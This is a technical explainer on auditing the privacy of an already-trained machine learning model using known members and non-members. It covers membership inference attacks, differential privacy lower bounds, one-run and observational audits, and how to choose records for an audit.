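# Auditing the privacy of a trained model using known members and non-members

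## What a privacy audit measures and what the auditor controls

A privacy audit is an empirical test of how much a trained machine learning model reveals about the records in its training data. Neural networks memorise part of their training data, so a person with access to the model can sometimes work out whose records it was trained on, infer sensitive details about those people, or reconstruct the records. The auditor attacks the model as such a person would, counts how often the attack succeeds, and uses the count to set an upper limit on how private the training procedure can be.

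In most audits, the auditor controls training, either by retraining the model many times or by deciding by coin flip which records enter a single training run. These are interventional audits. An auditor of a large commercial model, or of any model that has already been trained, can do neither. This auditor has only the model, some records known to be in its training data, and some known not to be. An audit that uses only these is an observational audit.

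### Members, attacks and scores

A training algorithm takes a dataset and returns the parameters of a model. It usually involves some randomness, such as in the starting parameters, the order of records, and sometimes deliberately added noise. A record in the dataset is a member of the resulting model, and any other record is a non-member. A membership inference attack is a procedure that guesses from the model's behaviour whether a given record is a member. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a dataset contains only patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

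Attacks usually give each record a number, the membership score, and guess "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the record. For an image classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident correct answer has a loss near 0 and an even split between two labels has a loss of about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss, and thus a high score, suggests membership. However, easy records have a low loss whether or not they are members.

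The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

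Average measures such as accuracy and AUC can mislead. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, but at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was much better at recognising non-members, and was right every time on the 1% of images with the highest losses. An attack that identified a few members with near certainty and did no better than chance on the rest would be a worse threat to privacy, yet have a lower AUC. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR.

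They also built a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains "shadow models" with and without the record in question to learn how membership changes that record's score. At low FPRs, it succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is still widely regarded as the state of the art at low FPRs among attacks that only query the model.

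### Differential privacy

The usual yardstick for leakage is differential privacy (DP), a limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. An algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small additive allowance. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*). For example, to publish the average cholesterol level of a group of patients, one adds enough noise to hide any single patient's contribution but little enough to keep the average usable. DP-SGD, the most common private training method for neural networks, does much the same at every training step by capping each record's influence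 and adding Gaussian noise.

Dong and colleagues explain the definition through an attacker who wants to know whether one person, Alice, is in the data. Against an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, every attack has a TPR of at most e^ε · FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% FPR has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting Alice when she is there.

Two numbers summarise this limit rather crudely. A trade-off function gives the whole of it: for each FPR α, the lowest false negative rate (the share of members missed, or 1 − TPR) that any attack can reach. μ-Gaussian DP, or μ-GDP, sets the limit with one particular family of curves. An algorithm satisfies it if deciding whether Alice's record went in is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a number came from a Gaussian with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The limiting curve is

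G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

When μ = 1 and the FPR is 1%, the attacker sets the threshold at 2.33, because only 1% of draws from the mean-0 Gaussian exceed it. A draw from the mean-1 Gaussian exceeds 2.33 only if it lands more than 1.33 above its mean, which happens about 9% of the time. So no attack on a 1-GDP algorithm can identify more than about 9% of members at that FPR. The same calculation gives the following limits for other values of μ.

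| μ | Most members an attack can catch at 1% FPR | Lowest level both error rates can reach together | Reading by Dong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3% | 40% | reasonably private |
| 1 | 9% | 31% | borderline |
| 3 | 75% | 7% | basically non-private |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | promises almost nothing |

A μ-GDP guarantee converts exactly into (ε, δ) guarantees, with one ε for each δ. For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 4.4. No further calculation on the algorithm's output can weaken either kind of guarantee, a property called post-processing. A membership score is such a calculation, so the limits apply to every possible attack.

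### Why a successful attack gives a lower bound

An audit uses the same inequality to infer a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. Ignoring sampling error for now, suppose an attack catches 9% of members at a 1% FPR. With δ = 0, the TPR cannot exceed e^ε times the FPR, so e^ε is at least 9 and ε is at least about 2.2. A vendor's claim of ε = 1 would therefore be false. On the Gaussian scale, the same result implies that μ is at least about 1. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies this reasoning to differential privacy libraries, where a single TPR/FPR pair outside the theoretical limit disproves the claimed (ε, δ).

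A failed attack does not show that the algorithm is private, because the attack may be weak. The loss attack on CIFAR-10, for example, would have found nothing at a 0.1% FPR. The choice of records also matters, because DP covers the worst possible pair of datasets and the auditor tests only a few. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed training records to leave as visible a trace as possible in a DP-SGD model. Their lower bounds on ε were roughly ten times higher than earlier methods could produce, although the privacy of DP-SGD had not changed. They compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where attempts to break a cipher can discredit it or lend it some credibility, but nobody can hope to anticipate all future attacks.

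An upper bound on ε has to come from a mathematical proof. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, audited an image classifier with a proved guarantee of ε ≤ 4 and found ε ≥ 1.8. The true ε is presumably between the two. If their lower bound had been convincingly above 4, the proof or the code would have contained an error. Most deployed models have no proved guarantee. An auditor can still compute a lower bound for them, since the method needs only the model's outputs, but has no upper bound to compare it with.

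### When an audit is valid

Auditors estimate error rates from a finite number of trials, so a run of lucky guesses could lead them to reject a true privacy claim. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, call an audit p-valid if it rejects a claim that the algorithm satisfies with probability at most p. The auditor tests a range of claims (μ ≤ 0.1, μ ≤ 0.2 and so on) and reports the largest value of μ whose claim is rejected. This value is the privacy lower bound, and it holds at 95% confidence when p = 0.05.

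The 95% confidence level describes the audit procedure. If many auditors repeated the audit independently, at least 95% of their lower bounds would lie at or below the true value. Steinke and colleagues state explicitly that this differs from being 95% sure about the particular algorithm being audited.

A useful lower bound must be close to the true value as well as valid, since an auditor who always answers "μ is at least 0" is never wrong. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) calls an audit asymptotically tight if, for some pair of training sets, its bounds approach the true parameters as the number of rounds grows. With few rounds, even a perfect attack gives only a modest bound. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with 500 trainings on each of two datasets and an attack that never errs, the largest lower bound on ε that an auditor can certify at 99% confidence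 is 4.54, although the true value might be infinite.

Auditors can also lose validity by accident. Many try a range of thresholds on the same scores and report whichever gives the highest bound. Each bound holds at the stated confidence if the auditor chose its threshold in advance, but the highest of them is partly due to luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recomputed published audits and found that such bounds exceeded the proved upper limits up to four times as often as the stated confidence allows. Valid methods gave bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated lower bound stays below the proved upper limit. Auditors can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold beforehand, choosing it on separate data, or correcting the confidence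 level for the number of thresholds tried.

### One algorithm, one model

DP is a property of an algorithm. It depends on the distribution of models that repeated training runs would produce, but the auditor of a finished model sees only one draw from that distribution. If an algorithm leaked nothing 999 times in 1,000 and published its entire training set the other time, nearly every audit of a single model would find nothing. The resulting lower bound of 0 would be valid but useless as evidence that the algorithm is safe.

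"Private model" is therefore shorthand for a model produced by a private training procedure. Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024) state this usage in *PANORAMIA*, which presents an observational method. They call a model ε-DP when an ε-DP training procedure produced it.

A single trained model can still be informative because it has many members. An attack's success on hundreds of records in one model can substitute for its success on one record across hundreds of models. Whether this substitution is valid depends on how the records became members.

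### Three ways to run an audit

| Regime | What the auditor must control | Trainings of the audited model | Where the randomness comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-run | the training data and the whole pipeline | hundreds or more | repeated, independent training |
| One-run | which audit records enter, before training starts | one | a coin flip for each record |
| Observational | nothing in training | none | the sampling of records, which the auditor has to assume |

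In a **multi-run** audit, the auditor takes a dataset and one additional record, often a "canary" built to be easy to detect. They train the model many times with the canary and many times without it, using a new random seed each time, and compute the canary's membership score in every model. They estimate the FPR as the share of models trained without the canary in which its score is above the threshold, and the false negative rate as the share of models trained with it in which its score is below. Because the training runs are independent, the error counts follow binomial distributions and standard confidence intervals apply. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at far more than 100 training runs, which is infeasible for a model that takes thousands of GPU days to train once.

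**One-run.** Steinke and colleagues replaced the many trainings with many records. The auditor

1. picks m audit records and flips a fair coin for each;
2. trains once, on the rest of the data plus the records whose coin came up heads;
3. scores all m records, guesses "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstains on those in between;
4. counts the correct guesses.

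If the algorithm is ε-DP (with δ = 0), the chance of guessing any one coin flip correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. A hit rate too far above this bound to be due to chance refutes the claim that the algorithm is ε-DP.

The single run can be the one the owner already planned. However, someone has to flip the coins before training begins, and the owner has to leave out the records whose coin came up tails. Canaries can also slightly reduce the model's accuracy, though the loss was under 5% in Steinke and colleagues' experiment. The bounds tend to be looser as well. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* notes that one-run audits of certain algorithms seem not to be asymptotically tight, and Dagréou and colleagues report that canaries in the same run interfere with one another, which lowers their scores and weakens the audit.

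In an **observational** audit, no one randomly assigns records to be members or non-members. The auditor cannot insert canaries, control which records enter the training set, or retrain the model (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026, *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*). Cebere and colleagues call this approach Zero-Run auditing and describe its steps. The auditor obtains the model or the ability to query it, gathers known members and known non-members, and runs a membership inference attack on both sets. Because the sets may differ in ways unrelated to the model, the auditor then corrects for the difference before computing a bound. This takes comparatively little computation, since the auditor only has to score the records and train any auxiliary models the correction needs.

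The randomness now depends on an assumption about sampling. If the members and non-members are independent samples of equal size from the same distribution, the labels behave like coin flips, and Yang and colleagues note that the one-run calculation remains valid even though the audit began after training. A test set that the developers split off at random would provide suitable non-members. When the two populations differ (distribution shift), a record's content gives information about its membership, so an attack can do well even if the model leaks nothing.

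*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) studies an attacker who tries to infer a record's label instead of its presence in the training data. Its method creates the uncertainty after training, using a proxy distribution for the labels, and can use the entire dataset as audit records. According to Cebere and colleagues, label privacy is a weaker guarantee than full DP, and the method cannot correct for general shifts in the records' features.

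### The causal reading

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the three regimes in terms of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate effects from associations. The treatment is putting a record into the training set, and the outcome is the record's membership score. Every record has two potential scores, one if it is in the training set and one if it is not, and memorisation is the difference between them. Because the auditor sees only one of the two scores, this difference cannot be observed for a single record, but under the right conditions its average over a population can be estimated.

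A multi-run audit is a randomised controlled trial. For each record, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains a separate model. Apart from chance, only inclusion can explain a gap between the average scores of members and non-members.

A one-run audit is a randomised trial with interference, which means that one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. Vaccine trials have this problem, since a person's risk falls when their neighbours are vaccinated. In a one-run audit, all the records share a model, so including one shifts the scores of the others. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. To estimate average memorisation accurately, Even and colleagues have to assume that the training algorithm is stable, roughly that no single record changes the loss on the others by much. In their tests on linear regression,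 multi-run and one-run results were nearly the same. The lower bound of Steinke and colleagues needs no such assumption. It holds however the scores depend on one another, although interference can make it smaller.

An observational audit has the same interference and also confounding, where some feature of the records influences both the treatment and the outcome. In a typical evaluation of a language model, the members are Wikipedia articles from before the training cutoff and the non-members are articles from after it. An article's date determines whether it could have been in the training data. The date also correlates with topic and style, which affect the loss whether or not the model trained on the article. Comparing the scores of members and non-members therefore mixes the effect of training with the effects of topic and style. Doctors have the same problem when they compare patients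 who chose a drug with patients who did not.

As in medicine, the remedy is to adjust for the records' features, so that the auditor compares members with similar non-members. This requires overlap, meaning that records like the members also occur among the non-members, and vice versa. If a record's content reveals whether it is a member, no adjustment can isolate the part of the difference between the groups that is due to the model.

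### Who needs an observational audit

An auditor who can randomise which examples are used in training should do so. The case for the observational regime is that many people with a legitimate interest in the audit's result cannot randomise.

Outside auditors and regulators need the provider's cooperation to run an interventional audit of a commercial language model. Cebere and colleagues describe an "accountability gap" in which the systems with the greatest privacy risks are also the hardest to examine independently. Even and colleagues report that data protection authorities have begun to recommend attack-based tests for deciding whether a trained model itself counts as personal data. Copyright lawsuits also depend on whether particular works were in the training set.

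Kazmi and colleagues add another possible auditor, a contributor of training data. For example, a hospital may take part in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their raw records. The hospital knows exactly which of its records were used and wants to know how much the final model reveals about those patients. Canaries would not answer that question, because they measure the leakage of artificial worst cases.

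Even a model's owner cannot withhold records at random if they decide on an audit after training has finished. An owner who plans ahead can do so, but the withheld records cannot be used for training, and according to Kazmi and colleagues, such an audit typically needs more of them than an ordinary test set contains.

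## Turning correct membership guesses into a privacy bound

In a membership inference attack on a single model, the auditor makes r guesses, of which v are correct. Observational audits use these two numbers to compute a privacy lower bound, with a calculation that Steinke and colleagues designed for one-run audits. In a one-run audit, a fair coin flip decides whether each audit record enters training. The proof uses the coin flips in only one step, so under the right conditions the calculation is valid without them.

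### The binomial limit

Suppose the training algorithm is ε-DP with δ = 0. The attack sees the model, guesses "member" or "non-member" for r of the m audit records, and abstains on the rest. Steinke and colleagues prove that the chance of v or more correct guesses is at most

P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The attack can do no better than if each of its r guesses were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1.1, this probability is 75%. An attack that makes 100 guesses may well get 75 right, but the chance that it gets at least 90 right is less than one in a thousand.

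The proof fixes the model's output, and with it the guesses, and then goes through the records one at a time. Before anyone looks at the model, record i is in the training set with probability ½, however the earlier coins landed. Bayes' rule gives the probability after seeing the output:

P(in | output) = ½ · P(output | in) / [½ · P(output | in) + ½ · P(output | out)] = 1 / [1 + P(output | out) / P(output | in)].

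DP keeps the ratio in the last expression between e^−ε and e^ε, so the probability that the record is in lies between 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and so does the probability that it is out. Either guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even given the answers for all earlier records. Adding up r such guesses gives the binomial limit.

The argument does not require the records' scores to be independent, so it works with a single model. Earlier researchers also attacked many records in one model to save computation, but they had to assume independence to get error bars.

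No one can improve the limit without knowing more about the algorithm, because randomised response reaches it. This algorithm publishes each record's coin truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reversed otherwise, so an attacker who guesses the published values is right exactly as often as the theorem allows.

When δ is above 0, some outputs may reveal far more than ε permits, although they are rare. Steinke and colleagues allow for them by granting the attack some free correct guesses, at most 2mδ on average. With W for the binomial variable above, the limit becomes

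P[W ≥ v] + 2mδ · max over i of (P[W ≥ v − i] − P[W ≥ v]) / i, for i from 1 to m.

The extra term is at most 2mδ, where m counts every audit record, including those on which the attack abstained. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 records, this limit is 0.002, so the auditor can nearly ignore the term. With 100,000 records the limit is 2, and the term can matter a lot.

### From a count to a lower bound

To get a lower bound, the auditor runs the calculation backwards. At 95% confidence and with δ = 0, the bound is the largest ε for which

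P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] ≤ 0.05.

An attack that gets 75 of 100 guesses right has a hit rate corresponding to ε = 1.10, but an algorithm that leaks less could also give 75 correct guesses by chance. At ε = 0.70, the attack is right at most 66.8% of the time, so the probability of 75 or more correct guesses is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore reject any claim that ε is 0.70 or less, and reports 0.70 as a lower bound on ε.

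The auditor can try many values of ε in this way without lowering the confidence level of the bound. The reported bound is too high only if the test rejected the true ε, which happens in at most 5% of audits however many other values the auditor tries.

The same calculation for other sample sizes gives the following bounds at 95% confidence, with δ = 0.

| Guesses | Lower bound on ε if 75% are correct | Lower bound on ε if all are correct |
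| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 8.1 |

The last column gives the highest lower bound on ε that the audit can reach. A model that printed its whole training set on request would have an infinite ε, yet 100 guesses could not show that ε is above 3.5. If all r guesses are correct, the bound is roughly the natural logarithm of r/3, so showing that ε is at least 8 takes about 9,000 guesses, all correct. Four guesses cannot show that ε is above zero, because random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time. An observational auditor who knows of only a few dozen members should calculate this limit before running any attack.

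Real attacks make mistakes, so the auditor also has to decide how many guesses to make. The attack is usually most reliable on the records with the most extreme scores. Guessing only on those raises the fraction of correct guesses but leaves a smaller sample. Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated records whose scores come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 and mean +1 for members or −1 for non-members. This is the case μ = 1, for which ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their best lower bound on ε was 2.675, from 1,510 guesses of which 1,439 were right.

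Sampling error explains only part of that gap. Even with no allowance for it, a hit rate of 95% corresponds to an ε of about 3.0, because ε describes the most revealing outputs and few scores are that extreme. The δ term lowers the bound further, because the bound must hold even for a pathological algorithm that concentrates all its permitted failures in 5% of runs. In those runs, the algorithm reveals the membership of about 1.3% of the guessed records in this example, although δ is only 0.001%. Steinke and colleagues doubt that real algorithms behave like this, but they know of no general way to rule it out.

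### Testing the whole trade-off curve

(ε, δ)-DP constrains an attack's error rates only loosely away from one part of the trade-off curve, so pathological algorithms can satisfy it. In *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) keep the coin flips and membership guesses but test a claim about the entire curve. Such a claim is called f-DP, where f is the curve, or μ-GDP when the curve is Gaussian.

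Their calculation compares runs that differ in one coin. If the output stays the same and one correctly guessed record's coin flips, a run with k correct guesses becomes a run with k − 1. The claimed curve limits how improbable the runs with k − 1 can be, given the probability of the runs with k. So the auditor

1. supposes that a result at least as good as the observed one, c correct guesses, has a probability of 5%;
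2. uses the curve to find the smallest probability that c − 1 correct guesses could then have;
3. repeats this for c − 2 and so on, down to 0;
4. rejects the claim if these probabilities add up to more than 1.

A total above 1 is impossible. It means that under the claimed curve, a result this good must have a probability below 5%.

The f-DP version gives a substantially tighter bound. Dorseuil and colleagues reran both methods on DP-SGD models trained on CIFAR-10, correcting both for an error in how auditors choose the number of guesses (described at the end of this section). With a proved limit of ε ≤ 8, the original theorem gave a lower bound of about 3.1 and the f-DP version gave 4.4. Both audits were white-box, meaning the auditor saw every intermediate step of training.

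The f-DP audit bounds μ, and the auditor then converts that bound into these ε figures. The bound on μ is valid for any algorithm, but the conversion may not hold, because rejecting μ-GDP only shows that the algorithm violates the Gaussian limit somewhere along the curve, not necessarily at δ = 10⁻⁵. The conversion is safe if the algorithm's true curve is close to Gaussian, which is a reasonable approximation for DP-SGD. For a model trained without any privacy mechanism, the auditor would do better to report μ itself.

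### What can stand in for the coins

The coins appear in the proof only as the ½ in Bayes' rule, so it does not matter who flipped them or when. The proof requires that each record was as likely to be in the training set as out of it, given the content of all the audit records and the membership of the earlier ones.

Suppose a hospital shuffles 20,000 patient records, trains on half and keeps the other half as a test set. A year later, an auditor draws records from both halves. A record's content gives no information about which half it went into, so the probability that it was used for training is still ½. The shuffle can therefore replace the coin flips, even though nobody planned an audit at the time.

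Often there was no shuffle, so the auditor has to assume instead that the pairs of record and label are independent draws from a single source and that members and non-members have the same distribution. Cebere and colleagues note that both the original theorem and the f-DP version apply unchanged under these assumptions.

Each part of this assumption protects a part of the proof.

The bound assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution. This fails if, for example, some records are dated after the training cutoff, because their probability of being members is 0, not ½. The correction replaces ½ with each record's propensity score, discussed in a later section.

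The bound assumes that each record's membership was chosen independently. Suppose the audit set contains ten records from each of ten patients, and each patient's records were either all included in training or all left out. Once the auditor learns the label of one record, the labels of that patient's other nine are certain. The auditor makes 100 guesses, but only ten independent random choices determined the labels. Near-duplicate documents cause the same problem.

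If 80% of the audit records are members, an attack that always guesses "member" is right 80% of the time without looking at the model. Steinke and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for unequal odds. When a share q of the records are members, a "member" guess is right with probability at most q·e^ε/(q·e^ε + 1 − q). For a "non-member" guess, q and 1 − q are swapped. With q = 80% and ε = 1, the limits are 92% for "member" guesses and 40% for "non-member" guesses. Discarding members at random until there are as many members as non-members is simpler than using this version.

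Forcing the numbers of members and non-members to match exactly makes the labels slightly dependent, since anyone who knows 999 of 1,000 labels can deduce the last. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* analyses a form of the game that avoids this by grouping the records in pairs and flipping a coin to decide which one of each pair enters training. An observational auditor can imitate this by pairing each member at random with a matched non-member and using the attack to guess which one is the member. The resulting bound applies to DP defined by replacing one record with another, whereas Steinke and colleagues define DP by adding or removing a record. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so its ε can be up to twice as large. To state the bound in their terms (with δ = 0), the auditor has to halve it.

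### Why the bounds fall below the true value

Even with unlimited guesses and a perfect attack, one-run bounds can stay far below the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* attributes this gap to differences between the definition of DP and the guessing game, and illustrates each difference with an extreme algorithm whose ε is infinite.

Differential privacy protects the worst-off record, while the guessing game measures something closer to the average over the records guessed. For example, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen training record gives that record no privacy. But the auditor learns nothing about the other records and has to guess on many of them to get a useful bound, so the share of correct guesses is near 50%.

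Another is the algorithm from the previous section, which publishes its whole training set with small probability p and otherwise leaks nothing. The best possible expected hit rate against it is ½ + p/2.

The last example is the most extreme form of interference between records. Each record is a single bit, and the algorithm publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An attacker who knows every bit but one can work out the missing bit with certainty, and DP has to protect against that attacker. The auditor does not know the other bits, so the output does not help the auditor guess any of them.

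The one-run bound approaches the true ε only for algorithms that often reach their maximum leakage, and whose leakage the auditor can trace to individual records. Randomised response is such an algorithm, but DP-SGD is not. DP-SGD adds the influence of many records together at each step, and interference between them still accounts for a large part of the gap between its bound and the true ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also identifies interference as an obstacle. It treats the coin flips as a message and training as the noisy channel that carries it, so the audit measures how much of the message the auditor can recover.

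The bound depends heavily on the auditor's access. In white-box experiments, where they could insert canaries with artificial gradients, Steinke and colleagues got lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models with proved limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A gradient determines how the model changes in response to a record. When they could insert only images and saw only the final model, the bounds were much more sensitive to the setup. Too few audit images left a large sampling error, and with too many the model apparently lacked the capacity to memorise them all. Adding other training data also weakened the audit considerably. Steinke and colleagues are unsure whether better attacks would fix this or whether a model leaks less to someone who sees only its final version. Most observational auditors also see only the final model, and they cannot design their own canaries.

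Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, attribute part of the looseness to the guessing itself, because turning a score into "member" or "non-member" discards how high or low the score was. Their white-box audit of DP-SGD keeps the scores. At each training step, it measures how far the model's noisy update points in a canary's direction, and it sums these measurements over the run to get the canary's score. A sum of many such terms is close to Gaussian, so the auditor can fit one Gaussian to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded canaries. The lower bound is the smallest ε consistent with any pair of Gaussians in a 95% confidence region around the fit.

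On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε limit of 8, Agrawal and colleagues' method gave a lower bound of about 6.7, against 4.7 for the f-DP version and 3.3 for the original theorem. With 100 canaries, it gave tighter bounds than the other methods with nearly 2,500. They also planted three realistic bugs in DP-SGD, each of which raised the true ε from the claimed 8 to between 12 and 22. Their lower bound exceeded 8 for all three bugs, the f-DP bound for two, and the original theorem's bound for none.

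A single training run therefore contains more evidence than the count of correct guesses captures, but using it requires assumptions about the algorithm. The method's guarantee holds if the scores follow the two Gaussians, which requires that ordinary training records contribute almost nothing in the canaries' directions and that each canary contributes at full strength at every step. Agrawal and colleagues ensured the second condition by constructing the canaries' gradients directly, and their checks supported the first. An observational auditor has neither the intermediate updates nor such canaries, and there is no comparable reason for the scores of ordinary records under a finished model to be Gaussian. This auditor therefore has to count guesses, which gives a looser bound but works for any algorithm.

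### Choosing the number of guesses

Choosing the best of several thresholds after seeing the scores inflates a bound, and so does choosing the number of guesses, r, this way in a one-run audit. The theorem holds for a value of r fixed in advance, but Steinke and colleagues tried several values and reported the highest bound, acknowledging that this lowers the true confidence of their results. For each r, the bound is too high in up to 5% of audits, but these are not the same audits for every r, so the highest bound can be too high in more than 5% of audits.

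Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true μ and used the best possible attack. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting, with independent scores as in a multi-run audit, and took the highest bound over all thresholds. At μ = 2, with 100 scores for members and 100 for non-members, the reported bound exceeded the true μ in 1.8% of audits, which is within the permitted 5%. With 1,000 scores of each kind, this rose to 8.9%, and with 10,000 to 19.4%. More data brought the bounds closer to the true value but made them too high more often.

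Recomputing the two main one-run audits with valid methods lowered their bounds. At a proved limit of ε ≤ 1, the original theorem's bound fell by 34%, from 0.55 to 0.36, and the f-DP bound fell by 33%. At ε ≤ 8, the reductions were 13% and 15%. Not all of the reduction came from removing bias, because the valid methods are stricter than they need to be. In the simulations, they overshot in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable.

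Several corrections work for one-run audits, and therefore for matched observational ones:

- **Fix r in advance.** This costs nothing if the auditor has a good idea of what to expect from the attack, and can give a poor bound otherwise.
- **Hold out data.** The auditor chooses r on a random half of the records and computes the bound on the other half.
- **Divide the error.** To try ten values of r, the auditor tests each at 0.5% instead of 5%. In the earlier example of 75 correct guesses out of 100, this lowers the bound from 0.70 to about 0.50.
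- **K-fold.** The auditor splits the records into, say, five parts, chooses r on one part and computes the bound on the other four, then repeats this for each part. The highest of the five bounds is valid if each one is tested at 1%.

Auditors who train the model many times can also use an inequality that covers all thresholds at once, but it requires independent scores, and scores from a single model are not independent.

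Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold as a default because it was the best or second-best valid method in all their experiments. The auditor has to commit to a method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another case of selection. Trying several attacks and keeping the most successful is also selection. Cebere and colleagues tune their attack's decision rule on separate data and fix it before the final evaluation.

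Auditors with few known records lose the most from these precautions. With 100 records and five folds, each bound is computed from 80 records and must hold at 99% confidence, which lowers the highest ε that a perfect attack could establish from 3.5 to 2.8.

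## Choosing the known members and non-members

An observational auditor needs one list of records that were in the training data and another of records that were not. The process that put each record on its list replaces the coin flip in a one-run audit, so the choice of lists largely determines what the audit can show. The auditor also needs more records than it makes guesses about. Cebere and colleagues use some known records to tune the attack and others to estimate how the two lists differ, and compute the bound only on the rest.

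### How the auditor knows who is a member

The best evidence of membership is the training data itself. Pythia and OLMo are language models trained on public collections of text, the Pile and Dolma respectively, and anyone can look up whether a document is in either collection. A developer auditing its own model has the file that separates training data from test data, and a hospital that contributed patient records knows which ones it sent.

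For most commercial models, outsiders have to infer membership. Cebere and colleagues suggest using public material that almost certainly went into training as the known members, such as Wikipedia pages published before a language model's training date. Any particular page may still be missing from the training data, because developers filter and deduplicate what they collect.

A wrong label usually makes the bound too low. Suppose an attack correctly classifies 75% of members and 75% of non-members, and the auditor makes 1,000 guesses, half on each list. With correct labels, the lower bound on ε is 0.98. If a tenth of the supposed members were never in the training data, the attack correctly classifies most of them as non-members, but the auditor counts those guesses as errors. The measured accuracy falls to 72.5% and the bound to about 0.85. Wrong labels lower the bound more when the attack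 is strong. An attack that makes no errors supports a bound of 5.8 after 1,000 guesses, but only about 4.1 if ten of the labels are wrong.

The bound stays valid in these cases because the labelling errors do not depend on the model's output. If the auditor uses the model to decide the labels, the bound may no longer be valid. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 documents of unknown status, labels the 500 with the lowest loss "members" and the rest "non-members", and then runs a loss attack. The attack's guesses match all 1,000 labels, which implies an ε of at least 5.8, even if the model trained on none of the documents. An auditor who accepts a document as a member because the model can recite it is making a less extreme version of the same mistake.

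### Random members or the ones most likely to leak

The members can be a random sample of the training data or, as Cebere and colleagues note, a subset picked to leak as much as possible. Both give valid bounds, since the differential privacy guarantee applies to every record.

The choice of records can change the result a lot. Suppose 5% of the training records are so unusual that an attack classifies 95% of them correctly, and it does no better than chance on the rest. On 1,000 records drawn at random, the attack gets about 52% right, which is too close to chance to rule out ε = 0. On 1,000 of the unusual records, the lower bound on ε is about 2.7. This higher bound is closer to the worst case, which differential privacy is meant to bound, but the auditor needs a much larger pool of known records to find that many unusual ones. A random sample is better for measuring how exposed a typical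 record is.

An auditor who picks members by some rule has to pick non-members by the same rule. If the members are all patients with rare diseases and the non-members are ordinary patients, the disease alone reveals which records are members. The rule should also depend only on the records' content. If the auditor picks the members with the lowest loss under the audited model, the model's output determines which records are in the audit.

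### Four sources of non-members

A random held-out split is the best source of non-members when it exists, because the audit then needs no correction. For large models, it often does not exist, or only the developer has it. The Pile is an exception, though its validation and test sets make up only about 0.2% of the collection.

**Records dated after training** are available to everyone, and the date is strong evidence that they are non-members. But topics and vocabulary change over time, so an audit that doesn't correct for this can report leakage even when the training algorithm makes no use of its training data.

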